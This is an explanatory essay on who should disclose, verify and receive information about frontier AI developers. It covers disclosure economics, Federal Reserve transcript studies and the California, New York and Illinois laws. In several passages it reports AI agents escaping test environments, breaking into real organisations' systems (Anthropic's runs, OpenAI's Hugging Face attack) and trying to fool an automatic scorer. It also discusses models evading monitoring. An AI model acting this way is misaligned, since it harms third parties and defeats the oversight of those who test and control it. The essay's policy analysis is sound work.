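# Who should disclose, check and know what about frontier AI developers

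## The parties, the information and the duties to be divided

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They know far more about the dangers of those models than anyone else, because they run the tests, keep the records and use the newest models before outsiders have heard of them. Since 2025 the European Union and several US states have begun requiring developers to disclose some of this knowledge. It is still unsettled who must produce the information, who checks it, who gets to see it and who may withhold it. Company auditing and banking faced similar questions much earlier, and their record is useful evidence about which arrangements work.

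### What each party can find out alone

Five parties come into it: the developer, its board of directors, outside auditors, regulators and the public.

The developer means the executives and staff who build, test and run the models. In principle they can find out nearly anything about their own systems, but much of the information the company holds is in logs that no employee has read.

The board appoints the chief executive and is ultimately responsible for the company, but most directors do not work there. By default, they learn what the executives choose to show them.

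Without the developer's cooperation, an outside auditor can do little more than query the product on sale and study what the company has published. Most third-party assessments today rest on only that, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had cooperation from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a pilot exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave it access and information that no outsider could have obtained alone. They opened up their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer, and told METR how they use and monitor AI internally.

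A regulator sees what the public sees, plus whatever the law lets it demand. But to demand information, it has to know which company to ask and what to ask about. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the facts that would show a company falls under the rules, such as how much computation it used in training, are often facts the regulator can demand only from companies it already knows are covered. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for risks and how well the safeguards work.

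The public includes users, business customers, journalists, academics and rival companies, as well as people who never use AI but would suffer in a disaster. They can try out a released model and compare what they find, but they can learn almost nothing about an unreleased one.

### Why the risks are hard to judge from outside

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to define "frontier" models as highly capable general models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They wrote "could" because dangerous abilities can arise in training without anyone predicting or noticing them, so precautions have to start before anyone has proved the danger. They conceded that their definition was too loose for law, and suggested the amount of computation used in training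 as a first stand-in for it.

US state laws define a frontier developer by training compute, with the threshold at 10^26 operations, and add a revenue test of $500 million a year for "large" developers. Brundage and colleagues use performance instead, and count any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best. A developer can tell in advance whether it will cross a compute threshold, but outsiders cannot measure its compute directly, so they depend largely on the developer's own figures to know whether it is a frontier developer.

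Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, is probably the hardest thing to see. Kwon and Casper observe that a released model produces signals through user reports, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' attention, whether or not the developer wants it to. A model used only inside the company produces none of these. It may also be a riskier version of the released model. Developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and can give them access to company code or let them launch training runs.

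Kwon and Casper reserve the term for models used only within the company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, also count models that the company sells if they do sensitive internal work, such as generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The wider definition seems better, because a customer who tests the product learns little about what the same model might do with an employee's permissions.

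In August 2026, for example, Anthropic described an unreleased model it called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that the company had no plans to release it. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic wrote about it, and have no independent way to judge whether the description is fair.

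Unpublished test results raise a different difficulty, because the developer may not know what they contain either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found three occasions on which its models had reached the internet during an exercise and broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest case dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for about three months without the developer or its testing partner knowing. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed either. An order in June to disclose every known incident would not have revealed any of these cases.

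Publishing results does not fully solve the problem either. Brundage and colleagues note that readers of public documents can rarely tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result.

### Disclosure, evaluation, verification and audit

People who argue about AI oversight often use these four words as if they were interchangeable. Brundage and colleagues define three of them:

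- *Evaluation* is any measurement or analysis of the properties of AI systems, or of the organisations that operate them.
- *Verification* is the work of confirming whether a specific claim is true.
- An *audit* is a systematic examination, by a qualified party and on the basis of evidence, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to assure others that the information is accurate, that the organisation meets the relevant standards, or both.

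They use *assessment* to cover both evaluation and verification. Their glossary does not define *disclosure*, which ordinarily means giving information to somebody who lacked it, whether the whole world or one official. Disclosure does not by itself involve checking the information.

Suppose a developer announces that its monitoring system caught 95 of 100 attempts by a model to evade it. The announcement is a disclosure. An outsider who checks the test records and counts 95 has verified the claim. An outsider who tests the system on 100 new attempts that are harder to catch has carried out an evaluation, and might find that it catches only 60. Both outsiders can be right, because the developer's claim can be true even if the safeguard is weak. An auditor would want both results, and would also ask who reads the monitor's alerts, who can switch it off, and whether the company's own policy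 requires something better.

The "qualified party" in the general definition could be a company's own internal audit staff. Brundage and colleagues argue for *frontier AI auditing* in a narrower sense, which requires a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. They grade such audits by how much confidence the result deserves.

### Four jobs

Making a frontier AI developer transparent involves at least four jobs: producing the information, checking it, receiving it and publishing it. Different parties can do these jobs, as a hypothetical example shows.

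A developer is testing an unreleased model in a network that staff believe to be sealed. Overnight the model finds a way onto the internet and copies files from a university's server. The developer's security staff write up what happened from the logs. This duty, production, more or less has to be theirs because they hold the logs. An outside auditor compares the write-up with the raw logs and discovers that the model had also got out a week earlier, in a run nobody had searched. The regulator receives the full account, including the correction and the technical route the model took, and can ask questions or order changes. The board, which has read both versions, approves a short public notice that omits the route.

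These duties could be divided differently. The regulator could write the public notice, or the university could, since it has its own reasons to warn its students. The developer could also do everything itself, but then the public would get an unchecked account from the party with the most to lose. If the regulator receives the report but nobody is responsible for publishing, the public gets no account, even though the developer has met its duty to report.

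Each job requires different abilities. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say that a government recipient should have secure systems, technical competence, the authority to act and independence. They also sort the information by audience. Details of training and commercial plans would go only to government, while risk assessments and incidents would also go to independent experts and to other developers that submit reports. They acknowledge that some information is hard to sort. For example, a technique for making a model behave is a safety measure but also part of what makes the product good, so it is unclear which category it belongs in.

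Events can change the order in which these duties are carried out, so that the victim of an incident discloses it before the developer does. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the chronology. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21.

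At OpenAI's request, and within limits it set, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later examined the events of July 7 to 13, although OpenAI's staff had traced the build-up back to May. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. Even with these limits, the groups found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Press accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the agents could already generate those answers. The groups' report and OpenAI's both came out on August 26, and OpenAI's left out the prompt that its researchers had given the agents.

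### Reasons for secrecy and reasons for openness

Developers have three legitimate reasons to withhold information, one of which is to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues say that figures on how a developer divides its computing power, for example, could reveal its research strategy or alert rivals to a new training run. They also worry that news of a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up too. They propose that developers publish summaries, or publish after a delay, and give the details to auditors and regulators.

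Security is the hardest reason to dispute for withholding information. A precise description of a safeguard helps anyone who wants to get round it, and Charnock and colleagues include misaligned models among the possible readers. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to build chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts of its three break-ins to protect the organisations affected.

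The remaining reason is that people write more frankly for a small audience, and a company may open its files only to someone it trusts. METR's pilot gives an idea of what an assessor might concede for such access. Any of the four companies could drop out silently before approving the use of its information, and each could redact non-public details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. In return, it saw a great deal, and no company could veto the final report. METR designed the exit option partly to maintain good relations, so it is unknown whether the companies would have accepted stricter terms.

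Embarrassment is not on this list, but a developer could easily present it as any of the three. Charnock and colleagues accept that summaries will not remove a developer's fear of looking bad to regulators. A partial answer is to have someone else check the redactions. When Anthropic redacted parts of its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, it promised to show the hidden text to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

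The case for openness starts with the public's ability to choose. Customers can take their business elsewhere if they learn that a product is unsafe. But most people exposed to a catastrophe are not customers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. They can respond only through politics, and they need some idea of the risk to do so.

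Another reason to publish is to allow outside criticism. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. This supports giving trusted critics access more than it supports publication. The July incidents are better evidence for publication. Anthropic searched its old test runs because OpenAI had publicly admitted to the Hugging Face attack. A confidential report to a regulator might have had the same effect, but only if the regulator had passed the warning on.

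Openness also gives the public some control over the regulator. An agency that receives warnings in confidence can fail to act on them, misread them or go easy on a company it has grown close to, and nobody outside will be able to tell. This is a reason to publish at least what kind of reports the agency received and what it did about them, though not necessarily the reports' full contents.

These reasons pull in different directions for different pieces of information, which is why several channels exist side by side.

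| Channel | Sender | Receiver | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Developer | Public | Frontier AI framework (how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk); transparency report on a new model |
| Confidential report | Developer | Regulator | Risks from internal deployment; details of serious incidents |
| Board papers | Executives and staff | Board | Test results, incidents, disputed release decisions |
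| Audit access | Developer | Outside auditor | Internal models, logs, records, staff interviews |
| Audit report | Outside auditor | Board; in some cases the regulator; the public in redacted form | Findings, the reasons for them, recommended repairs |
| Staff warning | Employee | Managers, board or regulator | Evidence of danger or of a broken rule |
| Regulator's publication | Regulator | Public | Summaries of reports received; enforcement decisions |

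## How secrecy towards one audience changes what another learns

The channels in the table above affect one another. When a developer tells a regulator something in confidence, the public can still draw conclusions from the developer's public silence. How much people can conclude depends on what reasons the developer might have for staying silent. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s, mostly in firms that sell goods of uncertain quality. A separate literature on committees of experts covers what happens to a discussion once outsiders can read it.

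### Why silence can be informative

The basic argument comes from Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*. A seller knows how good its product is, but buyers do not. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but it cannot lie, because buyers can check what it says. Buyers therefore assume anything the seller withholds is unfavourable, so every seller ends up disclosing.

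Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that buyers pay each firm the quality they expect it to have. If no firm disclosed, buyers would pay each of them 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 would do better by proving its quality. Buyers would then know that the silent firms lie between 0 and 0.5, and would pay them 0.25. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 would disclose too, the price paid to silent firms would fall to 0.125, and so on until only the worst firm had nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. A firm can't avoid it by making a vague claim. If it claims only "at least 0.3", buyers treat its quality as exactly 0.3, since a better firm would have claimed more.

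There would be little need for disclosure law if customers punished any frontier AI developer that kept its test results to itself. Expecting them to do so assumes that they can verify the developer's claims, that disclosure costs nothing, and that they know the developer has the results.

It is already doubtful whether published AI test results can be verified. If a careless developer can issue the same statement as a careful one, customers will discount both, and the careful developer gains little by disclosing. Outside checking could therefore increase voluntary disclosure as well as catch false claims.

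The audience must also reward good news. A party with enough bargaining power can use whatever it learns to set harder terms, so even a firm with good news gains nothing from sharing it. A developer might worry, for example, that a regulator would make an impressive safety result the new minimum.

### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In his model, as presented in *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu 2015), a manager has information about an asset's value and decides whether to disclose it. Because disclosure is costly, the manager discloses only information above a certain threshold.

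The same evenly spread firms show how this works. A firm that discloses now receives q minus a cost c. A silent firm receives the average quality of all silent firms, which is half the threshold if everybody below the threshold is silent. A firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two:

q − c = q/2, so q = 2c.

When disclosure costs 0.1, the worst fifth of firms, those with quality below 0.2, stay silent, and buyers pay each of them 0.1. A firm of quality 0.15 would get only 0.05 by disclosing, so it stays silent, while a firm of quality 0.3 would get 0.2, so it discloses. If the cost rises to 0.25, half of all firms stay silent, and at 0.5 or above no firm gains by disclosing.

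In this model, a small disclosure cost hides the lowest-quality firms first. Buyers are right on average about the silent firms, but they can't tell a firm of quality 0.19 from one of quality 0.01. In AI safety, that could be the distinction that matters most.

Disclosure costs such as printing and postage have mostly disappeared, and companies already produce a lot of the information for their own use. The remaining cost comes from what rivals can do with the information. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. The computing figures that Charnock and colleagues discuss probably fit this definition. If a description of a safeguard helps attackers, some of the harm falls on people outside the company.

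The cost of disclosure depends on who receives the information. Suppose that publishing costs a firm 0.1 because rivals read the publication, but telling a regulator in confidence costs only 0.01. By the same formula, only firms below 0.02 would hide from the regulator, while all firms below 0.2 would still tell the public nothing. The basic case for confidential reporting is that a smaller audience can learn more.

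The confidential channel also changes what the public can infer. In the example, suppose everybody knows that the regulator uses its reports to remove all firms below 0.1 from the market. Buyers then know that silent firms are at least 0.1, so they think better of them than before. The threshold for publishing now solves q − 0.1 = (0.1 + q)/2, which gives q = 0.3. Firms between 0.2 and 0.3 used to publish but now stay silent, because buyers pay silent firms 0.2.

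This does little harm if the regulator removes the worst firms. But if it receives the reports and does nothing while buyers still trust it, the silent firms range in quality from 0 to 0.3, with an average of 0.15, and buyers still pay 0.2. The public is then worse informed than it would have been without a regulator. Bank supervisors face a version of this problem when they decide whether to publish stress test results. For AI, the problem strengthens the case for making the regulator's actions visible.

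### When nobody knows what the firm knows

Ronald Dye had found another reason for silence in 1985, one that applies even when disclosure costs nothing. Because managers sometimes have no information, a manager with bad news can stay silent and hope outsiders assume there is nothing to disclose.

Suppose that disclosure is free again, but buyers believe that a firm knows its own quality with probability p. The silent group now mixes ignorant firms, whose average quality is 0.5, with informed firms that have something to hide. With t for the threshold, the price of silence is

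t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

The numerator adds up the quality of the two kinds of silent firm, and the denominator counts them. The solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p. If buyers think there is a 75% chance that a firm is informed, informed firms with quality below one third stay silent. Even if buyers are 99% sure that a firm is informed, the worst eleventh of informed firms can still stay silent, because buyers can't tell them from the few uninformed firms.

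*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* discusses the same difficulty for witnesses, using the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general. Listeners were unsure of both the facts and how much he knew of them, and his motives were still unclear about ten years later.

For frontier AI, this is probably the most damaging of the failed assumptions. Anthropic's late discovery of its three break-ins shows that a developer can be unaware of its own incidents. Outsiders cannot distinguish a developer with nothing to report from one that has not searched its logs or one that is hiding what it found. Customers therefore cannot hold a company's silence against it when ignorance is a believable explanation.

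A duty to carry out particular tests by a particular date would weaken that excuse, because everyone would then know that a result exists. Any duty to report has to come with such a duty to test. In Dye's setting, a firm has no reason to avoid testing, since it can always keep a bad result to itself. A law that forces firms to report whatever they find removes that option, so some firms may prefer not to test if testing costs money. Letting firms hide their failures can create the opposite problem, because a firm that can hide bad outcomes and advertise good ones has a reason to gamble.

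### Watching decisions and watching results

The discussion so far has treated the firm's quality as fixed and considered only what the firm says, but openness can also change what people do. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studied an expert who acts for someone else and wants to look able. In his model, the person who hired the expert always benefits from seeing the consequences of the expert's action. Seeing the action itself can do harm, because the expert may ignore useful private evidence and do what people expect an able expert to do.

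In a simplified example, an expert must choose between a standard remedy, which is right 70% of the time, and an unusual one, which is right the other 30%. Half of all experts are able and always recognise the right remedy. The rest recognise it three times out of four, and no expert knows which kind they are. If the evidence points to the unusual remedy, then given these odds there is a 75% chance that it is right, so the expert should choose it.

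But suppose the employer sees only the choice and assumes that experts follow their evidence. Able experts choose the unusual remedy 30% of the time and weaker ones 40%. The employer therefore puts the chance that the expert is able at 43% after an unusual choice and 54% after a standard one. An expert who cares enough about reputation will choose the standard remedy even when it is probably wrong. If the employer waited and judged only by whether the remedy worked, the expert would do best to follow the evidence.

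Prat identifies two harms. The decision is less likely to be right, and the employer finds it harder to tell good experts from bad ones afterwards, because they all behave alike. Whether these harms arise depends on how the expert's evidence relates to the expert's ability.

An AI developer that wants to look responsible could fall into the same habit. It might run the tests that regulators expect and neglect a less familiar one that its own staff think more revealing. Judging developers by results alone is not a real alternative, because the result that matters most is a catastrophe. Instead of waiting for one to find out who was careless, a regulator could look at smaller results, such as incidents, near misses, and how often outsiders defeat a safeguard.

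### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on what happens when outsiders get access to a private discussion comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. When all seats are filled, seven governors based in Washington and the twelve presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks take part in the discussion, but only twelve of these 19 people vote at any one time.

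Federal Reserve staff had recorded the policy committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. They typed up nearly verbatim transcripts before reusing the tapes, and kept copies. Members believed that no record survived except the minutes, and most learned of the transcripts only during a conference call on October 15, 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new meetings. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

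This is an unusually good natural experiment because the change surprised most members and did not come from dissatisfaction with their debates. Researchers can also read what people said when they thought nobody outside would ever know.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) was the first study to use it. It compared the views that members voiced in 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, before and after the change. Formal votes hide most disagreement. Between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations that members voiced differed from the final decision, while 7% of their votes were dissents, according to *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026). Meade and Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice dissent once they knew that the public would read their words. A 2004 version of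 their paper reports the effect both for interest rates and for the "bias", the committee's leaning on future policy.

Iaryczower and colleagues measured disagreement at 347 meetings over those four decades. They counted a member as disagreeing if the interest rate the member recommended differed from the chairman's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before the change. Afterwards, their disagreement rate fell by about 10 percentage points, and the presidents' fell by about 4.

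Any before-and-after comparison is weakened because the economy changed too, and calmer times may give people less to argue about. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) dealt with this by comparing members with each other. Newcomers still have a reputation to make, so publication should affect them more than it affects veterans. The study followed the 19 members serving in late 1993 for about four years before and after that date, counted their words, questions and numbers, and used a statistical model to sort the text into topics.

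They also separated each meeting into two parts. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, usually from prepared remarks. In the second, the chairman proposes a policy and the others respond, with less chance to prepare and more temptation to agree. The table shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than a colleague's with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

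| What changed for newcomers relative to veterans | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements made | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Estimated probability of voicing no dissent | not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics when the committee discussed the economy and a narrower range when it discussed policy. They seem to have prepared more and argued less. As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, and the pattern disappeared almost entirely.

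The evidence for reduced dissent is weaker than the evidence for extra preparation. The 3.5% effect is small, and the measure is indirect because it estimates dissent from the topics a member talked about. When Hansen and colleagues applied their comparison to the measure Meade and Stasavage used, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The fall in questions is more striking. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed some short interruptions, but editors had no obvious reason to cut newcomers' questions more than other people's.

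To find out which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured influence by how well the topics one member raised predicted what colleagues discussed next. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to that of veterans, depending on the method. The researchers conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity, but they do not claim that interest-rate policy improved.

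Iaryczower and colleagues use a model to estimate how often members recommended the right policy, which they take to be tighter money in a boom and looser money in a recession. They find that publication made correct recommendations more likely overall, though it helped in recessions and did some harm in booms. They also explain the effect differently. They give little weight to extra effort, since members have large staffs to gather information, and argue that members suppressed their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. The estimate relies heavily on the model's assumptions about what members knew and wanted. Still, two quite different methods give results mildly in favour of publication, in a case that people often cite against it.

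### Where frank discussion goes

Transcripts cover only what people say in the meeting. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) argues that if the public can read the transcript, members will have the real debate in private beforehand and then stage their agreement. It gives the example of the Dutch parliament, which debates in public although politicians settle many decisions in private.

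Their model has three experts who must decide whether to change a policy they all initially favour. Competent experts see the truth and therefore agree with each other, so disagreement makes a committee look bad. In a closed meeting the experts can hide their disagreements, but outsiders can still learn from the decision. If the committee acts only when all three find evidence for a change, outsiders can infer from a change that the experts agreed. If half of experts are competent, outsiders raise their estimate that a given member is competent to 64% after a change, and lower it to 46% if the committee leaves the policy alone. So members who care a lot about reputation will sometimes vote for a change that the evidence does not support.

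A transcript removes this temptation, because outsiders can see the disagreement anyway, but it also gives members a reason to meet beforehand. If all three attend the pre-meeting, they behave as they did behind closed doors, and their decisions are distorted in the same way. If only some attend, they may settle the matter without hearing what the others know, and the result is typically worse than if the official meeting had simply been closed. Accountability still improves in that case, because outsiders get a clearer idea of what different groups on the committee think.

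Swank and colleagues found that the Fed's record was broadly consistent with their predictions, but they admit the theory is hard to test, since informal talks leave few traces. A former governor, Laurence Meyer, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The larger fall in disagreement among governors would fit their theory, because governors work in the same buildings in Washington. It would also fit Iaryczower and colleagues' finding that the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical president.

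Some evidence points the other way. When Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis without the governors, the main results got stronger, so private talks between governors and the chairman cannot explain them. The Fed also closely follows the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on open meetings, which makes a secret meeting of the whole committee unlikely, though two members could still talk by telephone. Defenders of openness can also point out that in Swank and colleagues' model, members distort decisions to protect their reputations even in closed meetings.

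### From committees to companies

The disclosure models apply fairly directly to an AI developer because they describe a single organisation deciding what to say about itself. Developers have room to stay silent because disclosure is costly, some claims can't be verified, and outsiders are unsure what the company knows. The models assume that knowledge is shared throughout the firm, but a developer's executives may not know what its engineers know.

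The Fed studies concern individuals whose names appear next to their words, so they bear on board minutes and on messages in which staff argue about whether a model is ready for release. If employees expect outsiders to read those, even years later, the less established ones may stop asking awkward questions. At the Fed, a five-year delay was not enough to prevent this. A published risk report speaks for the whole company, so a junior employee has no public dissent to suppress, and the studies are not a reason to withhold test results or accounts of incidents.

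Frank discussion inside AI companies could plausibly move out of writing, but this is a guess by analogy with central banks. The change would matter more at an AI developer because auditors and investigators depend on written records. They would have less to examine if a rule led staff to argue about safety by phone instead.

In March 2014 Andrew Tyrie, a member of parliament, asked why the Bank of England did not publish full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, as the Federal Reserve does. An independent review by Kevin Warsh recommended changes to how the Bank's committee met and defended its need for full and frank deliberation, according to LSE's *Warsh Review*. In August 2015 the Bank committed to a compromise, publishing transcripts of only the second day of each two-day meeting, with an eight-year delay. Members argue freely on the first day, and on the second read prepared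 statements explaining their positions. Warsh now chairs the Fed, and Ellen Meade, whose work with Stasavage began this line of research, expects him to seek more open debate in its meetings too, as Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*.

A developer could do something similar with a decision to release a model. The people responsible would argue in private, and each would then write a signed explanation for the board or an auditor. The Bank's first day is in effect a pre-meeting, but the whole committee attends it, which avoids the worst case in Swank and colleagues' model. A company would have to make sure its safety staff attended the private discussion too.

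## What developers must publish

California was the first US state to pass a law requiring frontier AI developers to disclose information. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its wording.

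### The framework and the transparency report

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must also publish a frontier AI framework. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI legislation, reproduces the law's full text.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the protections it then applies, and how it reviews both before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. Others are how the company responds to incidents, uses outside assessors, protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy), and handles the risk from internal use, including the risk that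 a model gets around the company's oversight.

The law sets no minimum standard for most of this. For instance, a company must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the clause does not clearly require it to hire an assessor. Companies also choose their own thresholds. Two companies could both cover the subject even if one treats a model as dangerous once it gives a trained biologist noticeable help with a weapon, and the other waits until the model can guide a beginner through every step.

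A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the change can take effect before the developer publishes or explains it.

A frontier developer must publish the transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer need only give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large one must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document developers already tend to publish with a new model.

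Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly for development or evaluation. The developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it keeps inside the company, however heavily staff use it. Anthropic's "Model 2" was one such model in August 2026. The developer's framework must still cover internal use in general terms.

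### How a company's own promises bind it

Several developers published frameworks voluntarily before 2026. If one of them skipped a test it had promised, it might have misled its customers, but no law specifically required it to keep the promise. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Failure to comply is a violation, and the state does not have to show that anyone was harmed.

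Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside team will spend two weeks trying to make a new model evade the company's monitoring before staff use the model extensively. Managers in a hurry cut the exercise to four days, and nothing goes wrong. The developer has still broken California law, because it did not follow its framework. If it also claims in its system card that it did, it has probably made a misleading statement as well. If a rival that promised only "appropriate testing" spent four days on the same exercise, the state would struggle to prove a violation.

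This gives lawyers a reason to replace numbers with vague wording. Critics can see when a framework is vague, and a company has to publicly justify any material weakening of it, so there is some pressure against doing this. But having to justify a weakening doesn't constrain a company whose framework was vague from the start.

In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI, which had written the framework, replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It conceded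 that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

SB 53 separately bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large frontier developers are also banned from making such statements about following their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the two required documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could break it. A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely announces that none of its models has ever escaped a test, without having searched its logs, would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable.

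Fines under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing a fine under it. The maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The law does not define a single violation, so a breach repeated across several models might cost several million dollars. Even so, a large company has more to fear from publicity or from other lawsuits based on the same facts.

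### What a developer may leave out

A developer may redact either document only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For example, a developer might say that it cut two paragraphs about a biological safeguard because the details would help someone defeat it.

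Nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction before publication. The five-year rule preserves the evidence in case the attorney general investigates, but an investigation depends on someone becoming suspicious. Anthropic went further than California requires when it promised in April 2026 to let external reviewers examine its redactions.

Summaries may hide more information than redactions do. The transparency report needs to contain only summaries of the risk assessments, and a developer can leave an awkward result out of a summary without having to justify the omission, as it would for a redaction. Suppose a developer attacks its own safeguard in ten ways and one attack works every time. The developer could truthfully write, "The safeguard resisted most of our attacks." That statement might still be misleading enough to break the law, but a reader would have no reason to ask about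 the attack that worked.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the same two documents as California's law, with the same permitted redactions and ban on false statements. But New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it *handles* each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it *approaches* each one. This gives New York a stronger case against a vague framework, though a court would have to decide how much detail is enough. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for every violation after the first.

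New York also created an office to run the law. The office sits within the state's financial regulator and can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The statute allows it to consider requiring developers to publish more, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident. California's legislature would have to pass a new law to add such requirements.

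Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Secondary accounts disagree about when its duties start. In the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to publish a framework begins on January 1, 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no start date, so it should apply when the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. For a year, then, a large developer in Illinois must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois does not yet require it to have one. In practice, it will already have one because California requires it.

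Illinois also requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. If the companies report comparable things, a researcher could compare their results without copying them by hand from long documents. From 2028, an outside auditor will check compliance every year and see the unredacted text. Illinois set the same maximum fines as New York.

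Both states also make large developers file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners, and both will publish a list of the companies that have filed. This partly solves a problem Kwon and Casper raised, that regulators don't know whom to question. It depends on companies filing, and those that don't face a fine of $1,000 a day.

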